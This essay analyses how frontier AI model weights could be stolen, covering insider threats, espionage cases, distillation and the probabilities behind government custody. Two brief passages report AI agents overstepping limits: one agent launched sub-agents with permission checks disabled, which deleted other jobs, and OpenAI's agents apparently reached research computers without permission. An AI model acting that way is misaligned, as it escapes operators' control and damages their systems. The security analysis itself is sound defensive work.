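$$\frac{2 \times 10^{12} \text{ bytes}}{4 \times 10^{4} \text{ bytes per second}} = 5 \times 10^{7} \text{ seconds} \approx 1.6 \text{ years}$$

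If the limit instead covers a whole data centre that produces a million tokens a second, an attacker could copy the file out in under six days. So the limit has to apply close to the machines that hold the weights. Developers also regularly move weights to new sites, so they need an approved way around the limit. An insider who can use or grant that approval could defeat the limit.

Karnofsky thought the bandwidth limits were a good bet but worried that they had drawn effort away from duller work that makes a company harder to attack in general. He also described confusion inside Anthropic about what ASL-3 was for. Some people thought it should stop even a skilled employee with authorised access from stealing the weights, while others thought it didn't cover such employees. He considered the stricter aim unrealistic in the time available.

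Anthropic adopted the weaker reading in its written policy. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it amended a footnote to exclude all "sophisticated insiders" and all insiders working for a state from the standard. Previously, the footnote had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The policy defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has standing access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. The standard therefore leaves out the people best placed to steal the weights, though it still covers an ordinary employee in sales or design, who would have to break in first.

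The footnote also matters for cloud companies. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critical post on an AI safety forum, points out that Anthropic promised to resist corporate espionage teams, and that these include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. All three sell their own AI models, and their staff run machines that hold Claude's weights. A thief who can get at the machine hardly needs permission to see the weights, so the reply that almost nobody at these companies has permission is a weak one. Anthropic could still be keeping its promise if such people count as sophisticated insiders, whom the promise doesn't cover, but the weights would remain at risk. The large cloud companies would lose a great many customers if they were caught stealing from one, which is probably a better protection than the policy, but it wouldn't deter a lone technician working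 for a foreign government.

Monitoring has gaps as well. ai.rud.is describes an incident in which an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started further agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many other jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs had disappeared. It believes the deletion was a mistake but can't confirm this because it wasn't logging that employee's use of AI. New controls would very likely block this now, though monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters.

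The CIA's monitoring had a similar gap before Schulte's theft. Anthropic wants to close its own gap by January 2027 by keeping central records of all its critical development work and using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. For now, protection against a determined insider with access to the weights seems to fall short of SL3, even at the developer that has described its controls most fully.

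### What a private employer may check

A clearance investigation goes much further than an ordinary background check. Lying on the application form is a federal crime. Investigators can interview neighbours and former colleagues and search government records that no company can see. Some agencies also require a polygraph (lie detector) test. Clearance holders have to report foreign travel and certain foreign contacts, and automated systems keep checking them for arrests and money problems.

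American law limits what an AI company can do by itself:

- Federal law requires written consent before an employer buys a background report, and the applicant must get a copy before the employer rejects them because of it.
- A 1988 federal law bars most private employers from using polygraphs.
- In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, employers generally can't ask about criminal convictions until they have made a conditional job offer.
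- California also restricts credit checks, but with an exception for jobs that give access to trade secrets, which should cover most people near weights.

Employers also generally can't turn down a permanent resident for not being a citizen, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires citizenship. In August 2026 OpenAI agreed to pay $3.2 million to settle a Justice Department case alleging the opposite, that it had favoured temporary visa holders over American workers, as Axios' *OpenAI to pay $3.2M to settle DOJ worker discrimination case* (2026) reports. A company that tried to protect its weights by avoiding applicants with ties to China could easily break the law, and it would lose many of its best candidates.

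A company can't simply request security clearances for everyone near its weights, because the government grants them to people who need access to classified information, and the weights of a commercial model aren't classified. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues concluded that protecting AI research secrets from the most capable states could require intensive vetting and limits on remote work, travel and communication, and that some of these measures might need government support.

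Developers also rely on other companies to vet people. Between May 2025 and April 2026, roughly 50,000 contract workers who rated or tested Anthropic's models could use them with the bioweapon filters turned off. Outside suppliers vetted these workers, and many of the suppliers had weak screening, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The workers couldn't reach the weights, but there were so many of them that a foreign intelligence service would have had little trouble getting someone hired.

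Better vetting has limits. Manning, Snowden, Martin, Schulte and Teixeira all held clearances when they took classified material. A clearance investigation is best at finding existing debts, foreign ties or a criminal record, and less good at predicting who will later become angry or greedy. A case at Google suggests that the duty to report travel and outside work may be more useful than the initial investigation.

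### What people have taken from AI companies

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began copying confidential files in May 2022 and uploaded more than a thousand of them to a personal account over about a year. He pasted their contents into a notes program on his company laptop and converted the notes to PDFs, which helped him avoid detection. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together. In 2024 the U.S. Department of Justice charged him with four counts of trade secret theft and said he had secretly worked for two companies in China (*Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*). It later added economic espionage in a wider indictment (U.S. Department of Justice, 2025). In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft.

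Ding spent months in China while Google employed him, and another employee scanned his badge at an American office to make it seem that he was at work. If Ding had held a clearance, he would have had to report both the trip and the foreign job. He could have kept quiet about them, but government checks look for unreported foreign travel.

The files Ding took would help someone build a cluster for training AI. They weren't weights, which are far too large to copy through a notes program.

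AI companies have also accused each other's staff of theft. In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files before leaving for a job at OpenAI. A month later it sued OpenAI, claiming that OpenAI had hired away xAI employees to get xAI's secrets. A federal judge dismissed the complaint against OpenAI in February 2026, finding that xAI had described what its departing employees did but had not shown wrongdoing by OpenAI. The judge let xAI submit a new version. These suits concern source code and business information. They suggest that employees take a good deal of knowledge with them when they move between competitors, though a company suing a rival has reason to overstate its losses.

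The best-known break-in by an outsider happened at OpenAI in early 2023. According to a July 2024 New York Times report, a hacker got into the company's internal messaging system and took details from a forum where employees discussed their latest technology, but didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff and the board in April 2023. They didn't tell the public or the FBI, because they believed that no customer data had been stolen and that the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The public learned about the theft more than a year later, and only because people inside the company told the Times.

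In a more recent case, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national who worked at OpenAI, on 9 October 2026. Prosecutors allege that in late September he connected an encrypted recording device, wrapped in toilet paper to disguise it, to a television in an executive meeting room at the company's San Francisco headquarters. OpenAI's security staff found it two days later. Agents then found an identical device in a bag he had left at the office. Prosecutors also allege that he had asked AI chatbots about the company's meeting rooms and its executives' calendars.

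Alfozan is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. The charge is not espionage or trade secret theft, and prosecutors have yet to prove it. Information Age reports that OpenAI fired him and said publicly that it had no sign he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers saw the case as a reason for tighter controls on what employees can access.

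A recorder in a meeting room could pick up research ideas and business plans, but not weights. If the allegations are true, someone who worked inside OpenAI targeted conversations, perhaps because they were easier to get. OpenAI found the device quickly, whereas most of the government thefts went unnoticed for months, but a hidden device is easier to detect than the secret copying of a file.

Not every intruder is a person: in July 2026, OpenAI's own AI agents reached the company's research computers without permission.

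### Has anyone stolen the weights of a leading closed model?

No public source confirms that anyone has stolen the weights of a leading closed model from its developer. The nearest cases are the two leaks that RAND counted. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. In early 2024 a Mistral model leaked, and the company's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. In both cases the weights seem to have leaked through recipients the developer had chosen, not from the developer's own cluster.

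The absence of confirmed thefts is encouraging, but it is fairly weak evidence that developers protect their weights well. Spies would keep such a theft quiet, as they do when they steal government secrets. A developer that noticed a theft might not tell the public either; OpenAI, for example, didn't disclose a security breach in 2023. California now requires large developers to report serious safety incidents to the state, but stolen weights count only if the theft leads to death or injury. Companies have also had valuable weights for only a few years, while the government's record of insider thefts goes back many decades.

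Probably no one has stolen a leading closed model's weights and then published them or sold them widely, because that would have been hard to miss. But the public evidence can't rule out that a foreign intelligence service has a secret copy.

### Distillation copies a model's abilities without its weights

Guarding weights doesn't stop a competitor from learning from a model's answers. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, as AFCEA's *CISA Warns AI Companies of Malicious Knowledge Distillation Campaigns* explains. It works like this:

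1. The copier opens many accounts with the stronger model's developer, often under false names or through intermediaries.
2. It sends the model a large number of questions and tasks, chosen to cover the skills it wants.
3. It saves the answers, along with any visible reasoning.
4. It trains its own model to produce the same answers to the same questions.

The last step is ordinary training. If $x$ is the question and $y_1, y_2, \ldots, y_n$ are the tokens of the stronger model's answer, training adjusts the copier's model to make this number small:

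$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the copier's model assigns to the next token of the answer. A probability of 0.1 adds about 2.3 to the total, while 0.9 adds about 0.1. So the total falls as the copier's model learns to predict what the stronger model would write.

Distillation gives the copier only an imitation, which may do worse on anything the copier's questions didn't cover. The copier also has to pay for a capable model to train. Stolen weights would give the thief everything the original can do, but distillation is far less risky because it needs no break-in or insider.

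In a joint warning on 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of extracting billions of tokens from American models over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. The targets included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to MeriTalk. CyberScoop reports that the agencies wrote that these campaigns "form the core" of the companies' AI strategy.

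Those figures help explain why distillation is hard to block. Billions of tokens over millions of interactions is very roughly a thousand tokens per interaction, which looks like normal use. Five billion tokens also take up only about 20 GB, or 1 percent of a 2 TB weights file, and they leave in answers the developer has agreed to send. A limit on outgoing data that would stop a thief from taking the weights wouldn't slow distillation.

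How much the Chinese companies have gained is less clear. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that distillation lets foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The models may only appear to match because a distilled model can do well on familiar tests and worse elsewhere. The Chinese companies also have skilled researchers, and neither the agencies nor the developers have shown publicly how much of the progress came from copying. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the government's plan would worry China's AI companies much.

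Developers can make a model's answers less useful to someone trying to copy it. Anthropic shows a summary in place of a model's full reasoning. For Claude Fable 5, it also has a smaller model rewrite much of the text between an agent's actions. To test these defences, Anthropic trained other models on real transcripts and measured how much they improved. With the defences on, the gains fell clearly in programming and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. According to ai.rud.is, the company described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against someone deliberately trying to get around them.

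Moving weights to a classified network wouldn't help with distillation if the developer kept selling access to the same model. Better defences against distillation could even increase the danger to the weights. Anthropic expects stealing them to become more attractive as it closes the easier ways to get at a model's abilities.

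## Does government custody raise or lower the total risk of theft?

Giving the government a copy of the weights raises the total risk of theft unless the government does enough in return to make the developer's own copy safer. If the government holds the only copy, the risk probably falls, as long as no more than a few hundred people could take the weights from the enclave. But sole custody is very hard to arrange while the developer is still training and selling the model, and there is no public example of it.

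### Two copies give thieves two chances

Let $D$ be the probability that someone steals the weights from the developer within a year, and $G$ the probability that someone steals them from the government's enclave. Suppose for now that these are independent, meaning that what happens at one place doesn't change the odds at the other. The weights stay safe only if both copies survive the year, which has probability $(1-D)(1-G)$. The yearly risk with an added copy is therefore

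$$1-(1-D)(1-G) = D + G(1-D)$$

Since $G(1-D)$ can't be negative, the total can't fall below $D$, however secure the enclave is.

Under sole custody the developer's risk disappears, except for copies that the developer failed to delete. If $L$ is the yearly risk from those leftovers, the total is

$$1-(1-G)(1-L)$$

This is simply $G$ if the developer deletes everything.

An added copy can still lower the total if it comes with help. Suppose the government takes a copy and in exchange helps the developer with security, which cuts $D$ to some lower figure $D'$. The deal reduces the total risk if $(1-D')(1-G)$ is greater than $(1-D)$, and rearranging gives

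$$G < \frac{D-D'}{1-D'}$$

Roughly, government custody lowers the total risk of theft only if the enclave adds less risk than the government's help to the developer removes. But the government could give that help without taking a copy, which would always leave a lower risk than doing both. The help therefore counts as a benefit of the added copy only if the developer wouldn't otherwise get it.

### Outsiders, insiders and the number of people with access

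Each of these probabilities combines the risk of theft by outsiders with the risk of theft by insiders. The weights stay secure only if neither group steals them, so the same formula applies. For example, a 10 percent risk from outsiders and a 2 percent risk from insiders give a total risk of $1 - 0.90 \times 0.98 = 0.118$, or 11.8 percent.

The insider risk depends on how many people could take the weights alone, $n$, and on the probability $q$ that any one of them does so within a year:

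$$1-(1-q)^n$$

When the result is small, it is close to $n \times q$, so doubling the number of people roughly doubles the risk.

Sella Nevo used the same formula in the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, arguing that no chief executive of an AI company has 50 employees they are at least 98 percent confident wouldn't steal the weights. Even with 50 such employees, the chance that all of them stay honest would be $0.98^{50}$, or about 36 percent, which leaves almost a two-thirds chance of a leak. Nevo's 2 percent doubt about each person has no stated time period and is far higher than any rate that the history of leaks supports, so the example is better as a warning about how quickly small doubts add up than as a forecast.

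### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates of the real risks. The developer has the 11.8 percent yearly risk calculated above. The enclave has an air gap, so its risk from outsiders is only 1 percent. Each person who could take the weights from the enclave has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so each year, about the rate that Snowden's theft implies for the NSA's administrators.

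If 50 people could take the weights, the insider risk is $1 - 0.9999^{50}$, or about 0.5 percent, and the enclave's total is 1.5 percent. If 5,000 people could, the insider risk is 39 percent and the total is about 40 percent. So with the same air gap, the enclave is much safer than the developer's cluster if 50 people have access, but much more dangerous if 5,000 do.

Sole custody beats the developer as long as $0.99 \times (1-q)^n$ is greater than 0.882, the developer's chance of getting through the year. Solving for $n$ gives the break-even point:

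$$n < \frac{\ln(0.882/0.99)}{\ln(1-q)}$$

With $q$ at 1 in 10,000, that is about 1,155 people. The table gives the enclave's total yearly risk for other values, assuming no leftover copies.

| People who could take the weights alone | $q$ = 1 in a million | $q$ = 1 in 10,000 | $q$ = 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0% | 1.5% | 5.8% |
| 500 | 1.0% | 5.8% | 40.0% |
| 5,000 | 1.5% | 40.0% | 99.3% |
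| Break-even with the developer's 11.8% | about 115,500 people | about 1,155 people | about 115 people |

In a small enclave with its own administrators, perhaps tens of people could copy the weights, which is below the break-even point in every column. With 50 people, the developer's cluster would be safer only if $q$ exceeded about 1 in 430.

Adding a copy looks worse. With $q$ at 1 in 10,000, it raises the total risk of theft from 11.8 percent to 13.1 percent if the enclave has 50 people, and to 47 percent if it has 5,000.

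The government could offset the risk from the smaller enclave by cutting the developer's risk from outsiders only slightly, from 10 percent to about 8.6 percent. If it cut that risk to 5 percent instead, $D'$ would be 6.9 percent and the total with the added copy would be 8.3 percent. The deal would then reduce the total risk as long as fewer than about 440 people in the enclave could take the weights.

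### Are the developer's numbers reasonable?

Nobody has measured $D$, but some people who work on the subject would probably put it at 10 percent or higher. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that workshop participants worried that many AI companies' security was still closer to a university's or a startup's, which left them open to hackers, insiders and unnoticed thefts. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, Dean (2025) polled security professionals anonymously at workshops. They agreed strongly that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030.

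The illustration's yearly risk of 11.8 percent is roughly in line with the poll, which asked about any frontier American model. At that rate, a single developer would have a 47 percent chance of theft over five years. If four developers each faced the same risk, and the risks were independent, the chance that at least one had its weights stolen within five years would be 92 percent. However, people who attend workshops on AI security may be more worried than their colleagues.

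The 2 percent for the developer's insiders may be too low. If the developer's staff have the same $q$ as the enclave's, 1 in 10,000, 2 percent corresponds to only about 200 people who could take the weights. Nevo said in 2024 that hundreds of people had access even at the AI companies that took security most seriously. Dean assumed about 1,000 at a leading company, though this counts everyone who interacts with the weights in daily research, and some of them may not be able to copy the file. If all 1,000 could, the developer's insider risk would be 9.5 percent and its total risk 18.6 percent.

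If $q$ is the same in both places, the comparison becomes simpler. The enclave can have more people than the developer, up to this number, before it loses its advantage:

$$\frac{\ln(0.99/0.90)}{-\ln(1-q)} \approx \frac{0.095}{q}$$

At 1 in 10,000, the air gap makes up for about 953 extra people with access. If the enclave's risk from outsiders were 5 percent instead of 1 percent, for example because of late patches, the air gap would make up for only about 540.

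Dean's estimate of $q$ is much higher. The forecast starts by assuming that about 0.5 percent of the staff with access to a leading American company's most sensitive information are working for the other side, a share Dean compares to the number of spies on the Manhattan Project. At that rate, 50 people would give the enclave a total risk of 23 percent, twice the developer's 11.8 percent. But to be consistent, the rate should apply to the developer's staff too. A developer with 1,000 such people would have about five spies and almost certainly lose its weights. Dean was also counting people who leak research secrets, which fit in a message or a person's memory, and far fewer of them could get two terabytes out.

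### Thieves can choose the weaker copy

The formula for an added copy treats the two thefts as independent, but a thief can compare the two sites and choose one. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) models this choice for terrorism. A defender protects two targets, and an attacker who can see the defences hits only one. If the attacker values target $i$ at $a_i$ and would succeed there with probability $p_i$, the attacker chooses the target with the larger $a_i p_i$. Making one target safer therefore makes an attack on the other more likely.

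Two copies of the same weights have nearly the same value to a thief, so a thief who can make only one attempt should target the copy that is easier to steal. *Alliances in Defense against an Opportunistic Opponent* (Deck, Foster and Song, 2012) reaches a similar result for two targets with separate defenders. If the thief chooses this way, the total risk is the larger of $D$ and $G$. In the illustration, that risk is 11.8 percent with 50 people in the enclave, the same as with no enclave, and 40 percent with 5,000.

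Because thieves turn to the copy that is easier to steal, an added copy that is clearly harder to steal than the original may add almost no risk, while an easier one sets the total risk. This also limits how much the total can fall when the developer gets help with security. If the developer's risk falls to 1 percent but 500 people can take the weights from the enclave, thieves will target the enclave and the total risk will be 5.8 percent.

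In Bier's model, a target can also be "too secure". Suppose half of all thieves try the enclave, perhaps because they already know someone there, and half try the developer. The average success rate is then $0.5 \times 11.8 + 0.5 \times 1.5$, or about 6.7 percent. If the government then cuts the enclave's risk to 0.5 percent, and 80 percent of thieves now try the developer, the average rises to 9.5 percent. When some thieves try the enclave instead of the developer, the enclave works as a decoy, and an added copy can reduce the total risk below $D$ after all.

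Relying on this would be unwise, because Bier assumes that one attack uses up the attacker's resources or exposes the attacker. A large intelligence service can hack the developer and recruit someone in the enclave at the same time. Several countries may also try, each with its own preferences. With many attempts under way, the total risk moves back towards the figure from the independence formula.

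The weaker-copy effect is more worrying for sole custody. Few thieves will bother with the enclave while the developer has a copy that is easier to steal, but all of them will target it once it has the only copy. The 1 percent and the 1 in 10,000 could both rise as a result, although they may have been low for other reasons. If both tripled, an enclave with 50 people would have a total risk of 4.4 percent, three times as high as before but still well under the developer's 11.8 percent.

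### A recruiter needs only one administrator

The insider formula treats each person as equally likely to steal, but a foreign intelligence service will target the people who look easiest to recruit. Nevo said that recruiters rarely just offer money. They often tell a story that suits the person's beliefs, for example that powerful AI should be free for everyone, or pose as a journalist who wants to make AI companies safer. They may start by asking for small, harmless favours, and later threaten to report those favours to the person's employer. Some states jail or torture the person's relatives.

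A person's political views can also be enough to attract a foreign intelligence service. Ana Montes had a clerical job at the Department of Justice and openly opposed American policy in Central America. Cuban intelligence noticed and approached her, and from 1985 to 2001 she passed secrets to Cuba while working in the American intelligence community.

A different calculation fits this threat better. Suppose each approach has one of three results: the person agrees (5 percent), reports the approach (50 percent) or says no and keeps quiet (45 percent). After a quiet refusal the recruiter tries someone else, and a report ends the campaign. The recruiter's chance of success is

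$$\frac{0.05}{0.05+0.50} \approx 9\%$$

These percentages are also only illustrative. The result is about 9 percent whether the enclave has 10 people or 5,000, because the recruiter usually succeeds or gets caught within a few attempts. A larger staff still helps the recruiter by offering a better choice of people to approach first.

Cutting the access list therefore helps less against a determined state than the insider formula suggests, and getting people to report approaches helps more. If only 20 percent of the people approached reported it, the recruiter's chance would rise to 20 percent. Nevo said that colleagues usually suspect something and that whether they report it is critical. The importance of reporting probably favours the government, because clearance holders already have to report certain foreign contacts.

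If a state runs such a campaign against the enclave, and half of those approached would report it, the enclave's total risk rises from 1.5 to 10 percent. A state can also run one against the developer, whose risk would then be 18 percent if its staff were equally willing to report it. Sole custody would still be safer, but by a factor of less than two instead of eight.

### More staff can also mean less careful vetting

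The formula also keeps $q$ fixed as $n$ grows. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear security, warned against a similar assumption in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*. After the September 2001 attacks, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan argued that extra guards could make a site less secure, partly because each new guard might be working for an attacker.

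Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, added that pressure to hire quickly can weaken background checks. According to a Stanford News interview (2017), vetting for clearances also often becomes less reliable when more people need them. If weaker vetting doubled $q$ in the 5,000-person enclave, its total risk would rise from 40 to 64 percent.

Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulates Sagan's argument. In the model, managers keep hiring guards until they think the site is secure, but their capacity to supervise guards stays the same. As the guard force outgrows that capacity, each guard becomes more likely to be an infiltrator. Security improves at first, then declines before it reaches the target. The decline depends on the assumption of fixed supervisory capacity, so the simulation shows how hiring could backfire but not how often it does.

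Bunn also saw an advantage in having more staff. A site with very few people may not be able to run a two-person rule, under which nobody can carry out a sensitive action alone. If every route to the weights needed two people, a theft would need at least two thieves among the staff. With $q$ at 1 in 10,000, the chance of having two or more in the same year is about 0.001 percent among 50 people and 9 percent among 5,000. Even the 9 percent overstates the risk of theft, because the two would have to find each other, unless one intelligence service had recruited both. A working two-person rule would make a very large access list much less dangerous, though a short list would still be safer.

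Bunn pointed out that no public data show how strong any of these effects are at nuclear sites. The same is true for weights. Unlike guards, administrators are there to keep the machines running, so adding more of them raises the risk of infiltration without necessarily improving security.

### Each transfer gives thieves another chance

The weights have to be moved to the enclave. *The classified frontier* (2026) describes how an OpenAI representative, accompanied by armed security officers, brought the weights of o3 to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases in May 2025. The representative delivered them by hand because the Venado supercomputer is on an air-gapped network.

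Armed robbery is probably the smallest risk in moving the weights, because stolen drives are useless if they are encrypted and the key travels separately. Preparing the drives may be riskier, because someone at the developer needs permission to write the full weights to portable storage, which a good security system would normally prevent. Someone at the other end then has to decrypt and load them. An insider at either end could make a second copy while everyone expects to see the weights being copied.

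If each transfer has a probability $m$ of theft and there are $k$ transfers a year, the enclave's total becomes

$$1-(1-G)(1-m)^k$$

Suppose $m$ is 1 in 1,000. One transfer a year barely changes the total risk, but twelve would raise it from 1.5 to 2.7 percent. The Pentagon has good reasons to want frequent transfers. Vincent reported that Emil Michael, its technology chief, said the leading model changes every month and maybe every week, and that the department had been wrong to rely on a single model that might fall behind. Using several suppliers protects against that, but it also requires bringing in more sets of weights, and an administrator with access to all of them could steal the best one.

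### Old weights are worth less to a thief

OpenAI's o3 was new when Los Alamos installed it on its Venado supercomputer, but as of late 2026 anyone can download stronger models for free. A thief who stole o3 from Venado today would gain little, unless the laboratory had trained it further on secret data.

How fast weights lose their value depends on what the thief wants. A country that wants to compete with American companies needs something close to the best current model, although Nevo thought a stolen model could still put such a country years ahead of where it would otherwise be. Nevo was more concerned about someone using a model to do something terrible, which doesn't get harder when the same company builds a better model. The danger from theft only goes away when a freely available model can do the same things.

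Dean's forecast put Chinese developers, which were then publishing the weights of their best models, about six months behind the American frontier. Suppose a set of weights loses its value steadily over six months. If a government installs a model and doesn't replace it for a year, its copy has an average of a quarter of its original value during that year. A 1.5 percent chance of that copy being stolen is then about as bad as a 0.4 percent chance of a new one being stolen. With monthly updates, the average value would be about 92 percent of the original, so the equivalent risk would be nearly the full 1.5 percent, plus the risk from the transfers.

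A government that is slow to update its models therefore adds less risk than the formula for an added copy implies, but it also uses an outdated model. The exception is when the military still relies on an old model. An enemy with the weights could then search them at leisure for inputs that make the model fail, whether or not better models are available elsewhere.

A model is worth the most to thieves when it is new, and at that point it has usually just finished training on the developer's own cluster. Sole custody therefore does not benefit from the model's ageing during the period that matters most.

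### Sole custody is hard while the developer sells the model

Suppose a developer trains a model, keeps it for three months of testing, then hands it over and deletes its own copies. At a yearly theft risk of 11.8 percent, those three months carry a risk of about 3.1 percent. Adding a full year in the enclave brings the total to 4.5 percent, which is three times the risk for the enclave alone but still much lower than the risk of leaving the weights with the developer.

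Deleting every copy of the weights is hard. Training produces checkpoints, which are intermediate copies, and the later ones may be almost as good as the final model. Developers also make compressed versions to save money. Nevo said that models can work reasonably well with only four of every 16 bits, so a forgotten file a quarter of the original size might be nearly as useful to a thief and easier to move. If there were a 10 percent chance that the developer had overlooked such a copy, and the copy was as exposed as the original had been, $L$ would be about 1.2 percent, and the enclave's total would rise from 1.5 to 2.7 percent.

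The people who work on the model are a bigger problem. Nevo thought AI companies in some sense needed hundreds of people with access to the weights, including those who develop models, run the infrastructure and study how models work internally. If they continue this work after the handover, they have to do it inside the enclave. Adding 1,000 of them to the original 50 would raise the enclave's total risk from 1.5 to 10.9 percent, at the same $q$ of 1 in 10,000. That is still lower than the 18.6 percent for a developer with 1,000 of these people, but the whole advantage comes from the air gap, because the enclave has slightly more people near the weights. Interfaces that let researchers experiment on a model without being able to copy it would help, but a developer could use them on its own cluster too.

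Sole government custody would end the developer's income from a model, because a model in an enclave can't serve the public. A company might accept that if it considered the model too dangerous to sell, or if the government paid enough. But when a model is already on sale, a government that asks for the weights will in practice get an additional copy, while the developer keeps its own.

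## Should governments hold the weights, or help developers reach the same protection?

Most people who have written about this doubt that a company can stop the most capable states from stealing its weights on its own. Some conclude that the government should run frontier AI development itself, and others that it should help companies protect their own clusters. If theft is the only concern, helping companies looks like the better option, because the government could lend them most of what they lack without taking the weights. But the most detailed plan for protecting privately held weights against such states, a draft standard from March 2026, only covers models that the developer keeps off the public internet.

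### The case for a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for governments holding the weights in June 2024. In "Lock Down the Labs", an essay in his *Situational Awareness* series, he argues that no company can hold out once a foreign state makes stealing its weights a top priority. He cites an unnamed security expert who thought that China would probably still get the weights even if a company ran a crash security programme, and that only something like a government project could bring the probability down to single digits. According to Aschenbrenner, the government can vet staff intensively, threaten leakers with prison, guard data centres like military bases and draw on what the NSA knows about state hackers.

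In *Situational Awareness*, chapter IV, "The Project", Leopold Aschenbrenner writes that security alone is almost enough reason for a government AI project, though he also wants elected leaders rather than chief executives to control such powerful systems. The arrangement might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing, or a joint venture between developers, cloud companies and the government, but he doesn't expect literal nationalisation. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and companies would develop civilian uses once the most dangerous period had passed.

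This plan avoids the main weakness of an added copy, because no internet-connected cluster would be serving the same model to customers. But the government doesn't necessarily have to hold the weights. It could instead vet a company's staff, guard its buildings and test its defences, and defence contractors are private companies too. Aschenbrenner's examples of foreign spying also include successes against governments, such as the theft of 22 million clearance files and the infiltration of an air-gapped nuclear weapons programme. He concedes that the government's record on security is imperfect.

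Gladstone AI reached a similar view of developers after a year of research. Its report, *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), says the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American developers. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* reports that Gladstone had unusual access to insiders and described attacks that could paralyse a data centre for less than $20,000. Gladstone's report also notes that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AI that matches human abilities. But if spies are already inside the companies, a national project that hires the same researchers would bring in some of the spies too. The report warns that a national project would be hard to secure.

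AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* says such a project would probably need better security than most of the guarded rooms where officials handle compartmented intelligence. During the original Manhattan Project, staff at Los Alamos lived on site and had to report contact with anyone outside their normal circles. AI Frontiers doubts that such rules would work today. They didn't fully work then either, since Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed the bomb's design to the Soviet Union.

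Some of the wider argument about government control has little to do with theft. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) calls for public ownership because he thinks AI is too dangerous to leave to a few very rich people. Adam Thierer opposes government control in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), and he believes such calls follow every big change in information technology.

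### Would one project be harder to steal from than several?

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note, is more cautious about centralising. One project would have fewer systems to secure, more money to secure each one and closer access to government expertise. But it would also be a more tempting target, so foreign states might attack it harder and sooner, before its defences were ready. Instead of centralising, the government could secure several companies or require them to secure themselves.

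Forethought points out that some weak points multiply with the number of projects, while others, such as staff and buildings, grow with total size. The insider formula from the previous section makes this concrete. Suppose three developers each have 300 people who could take the weights, and each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so in a year. The chance that at least one developer loses its weights to an insider is

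$$1-(0.9999^{300})^3 = 1-0.9999^{900} \approx 8.6\%$$

A merged project that gave all 900 people access to one set of weights would have the same risk, and a thief would get the best of the three models. Cutting the access list to 100 people would lower the risk to 1 percent. The three developers could also shorten their lists without merging.

Forethought concludes that a single project's weights would be harder to steal but that states would try harder to steal them, and it isn't clear which effect is larger. Centralising would probably do more to protect the weights from weaker thieves than from China, which would have both the skill and a stronger motive. Forethought guesses that centralising would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate so much power in one organisation. It is very unsure, and says that its authors aren't security experts.

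Some of its remedies for concentrated power would make theft easier. One is to let several private companies adapt and sell models close to the project's best. Another is to make a leading developer sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power. If the buyers hold the weights themselves, each sale creates new copies on other companies' clusters. A country that spreads power this way therefore has to accept more risk of theft, at least for the models it shares.

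### What companies would need from the government

Supporters of a national project often cite RAND. For example, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) uses RAND's work to argue that the private sector may be unable to secure very powerful AI. But RAND (2024) wrote that reaching SL5 would likely require "assistance" from the national security community, which is different from the government holding the weights. Its recommendations are for the companies. Sella Nevo, the report's lead author, has since proposed a national effort to get American AI to SL5, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*.

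RAND's most important advice on insiders is to cut the number of people authorised to access the weights. Some of the experts it consulted insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number falls to something like the "low tens", while others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. To get around this disagreement, RAND proposes giving most researchers an interface that lets them work with a model but not copy it.

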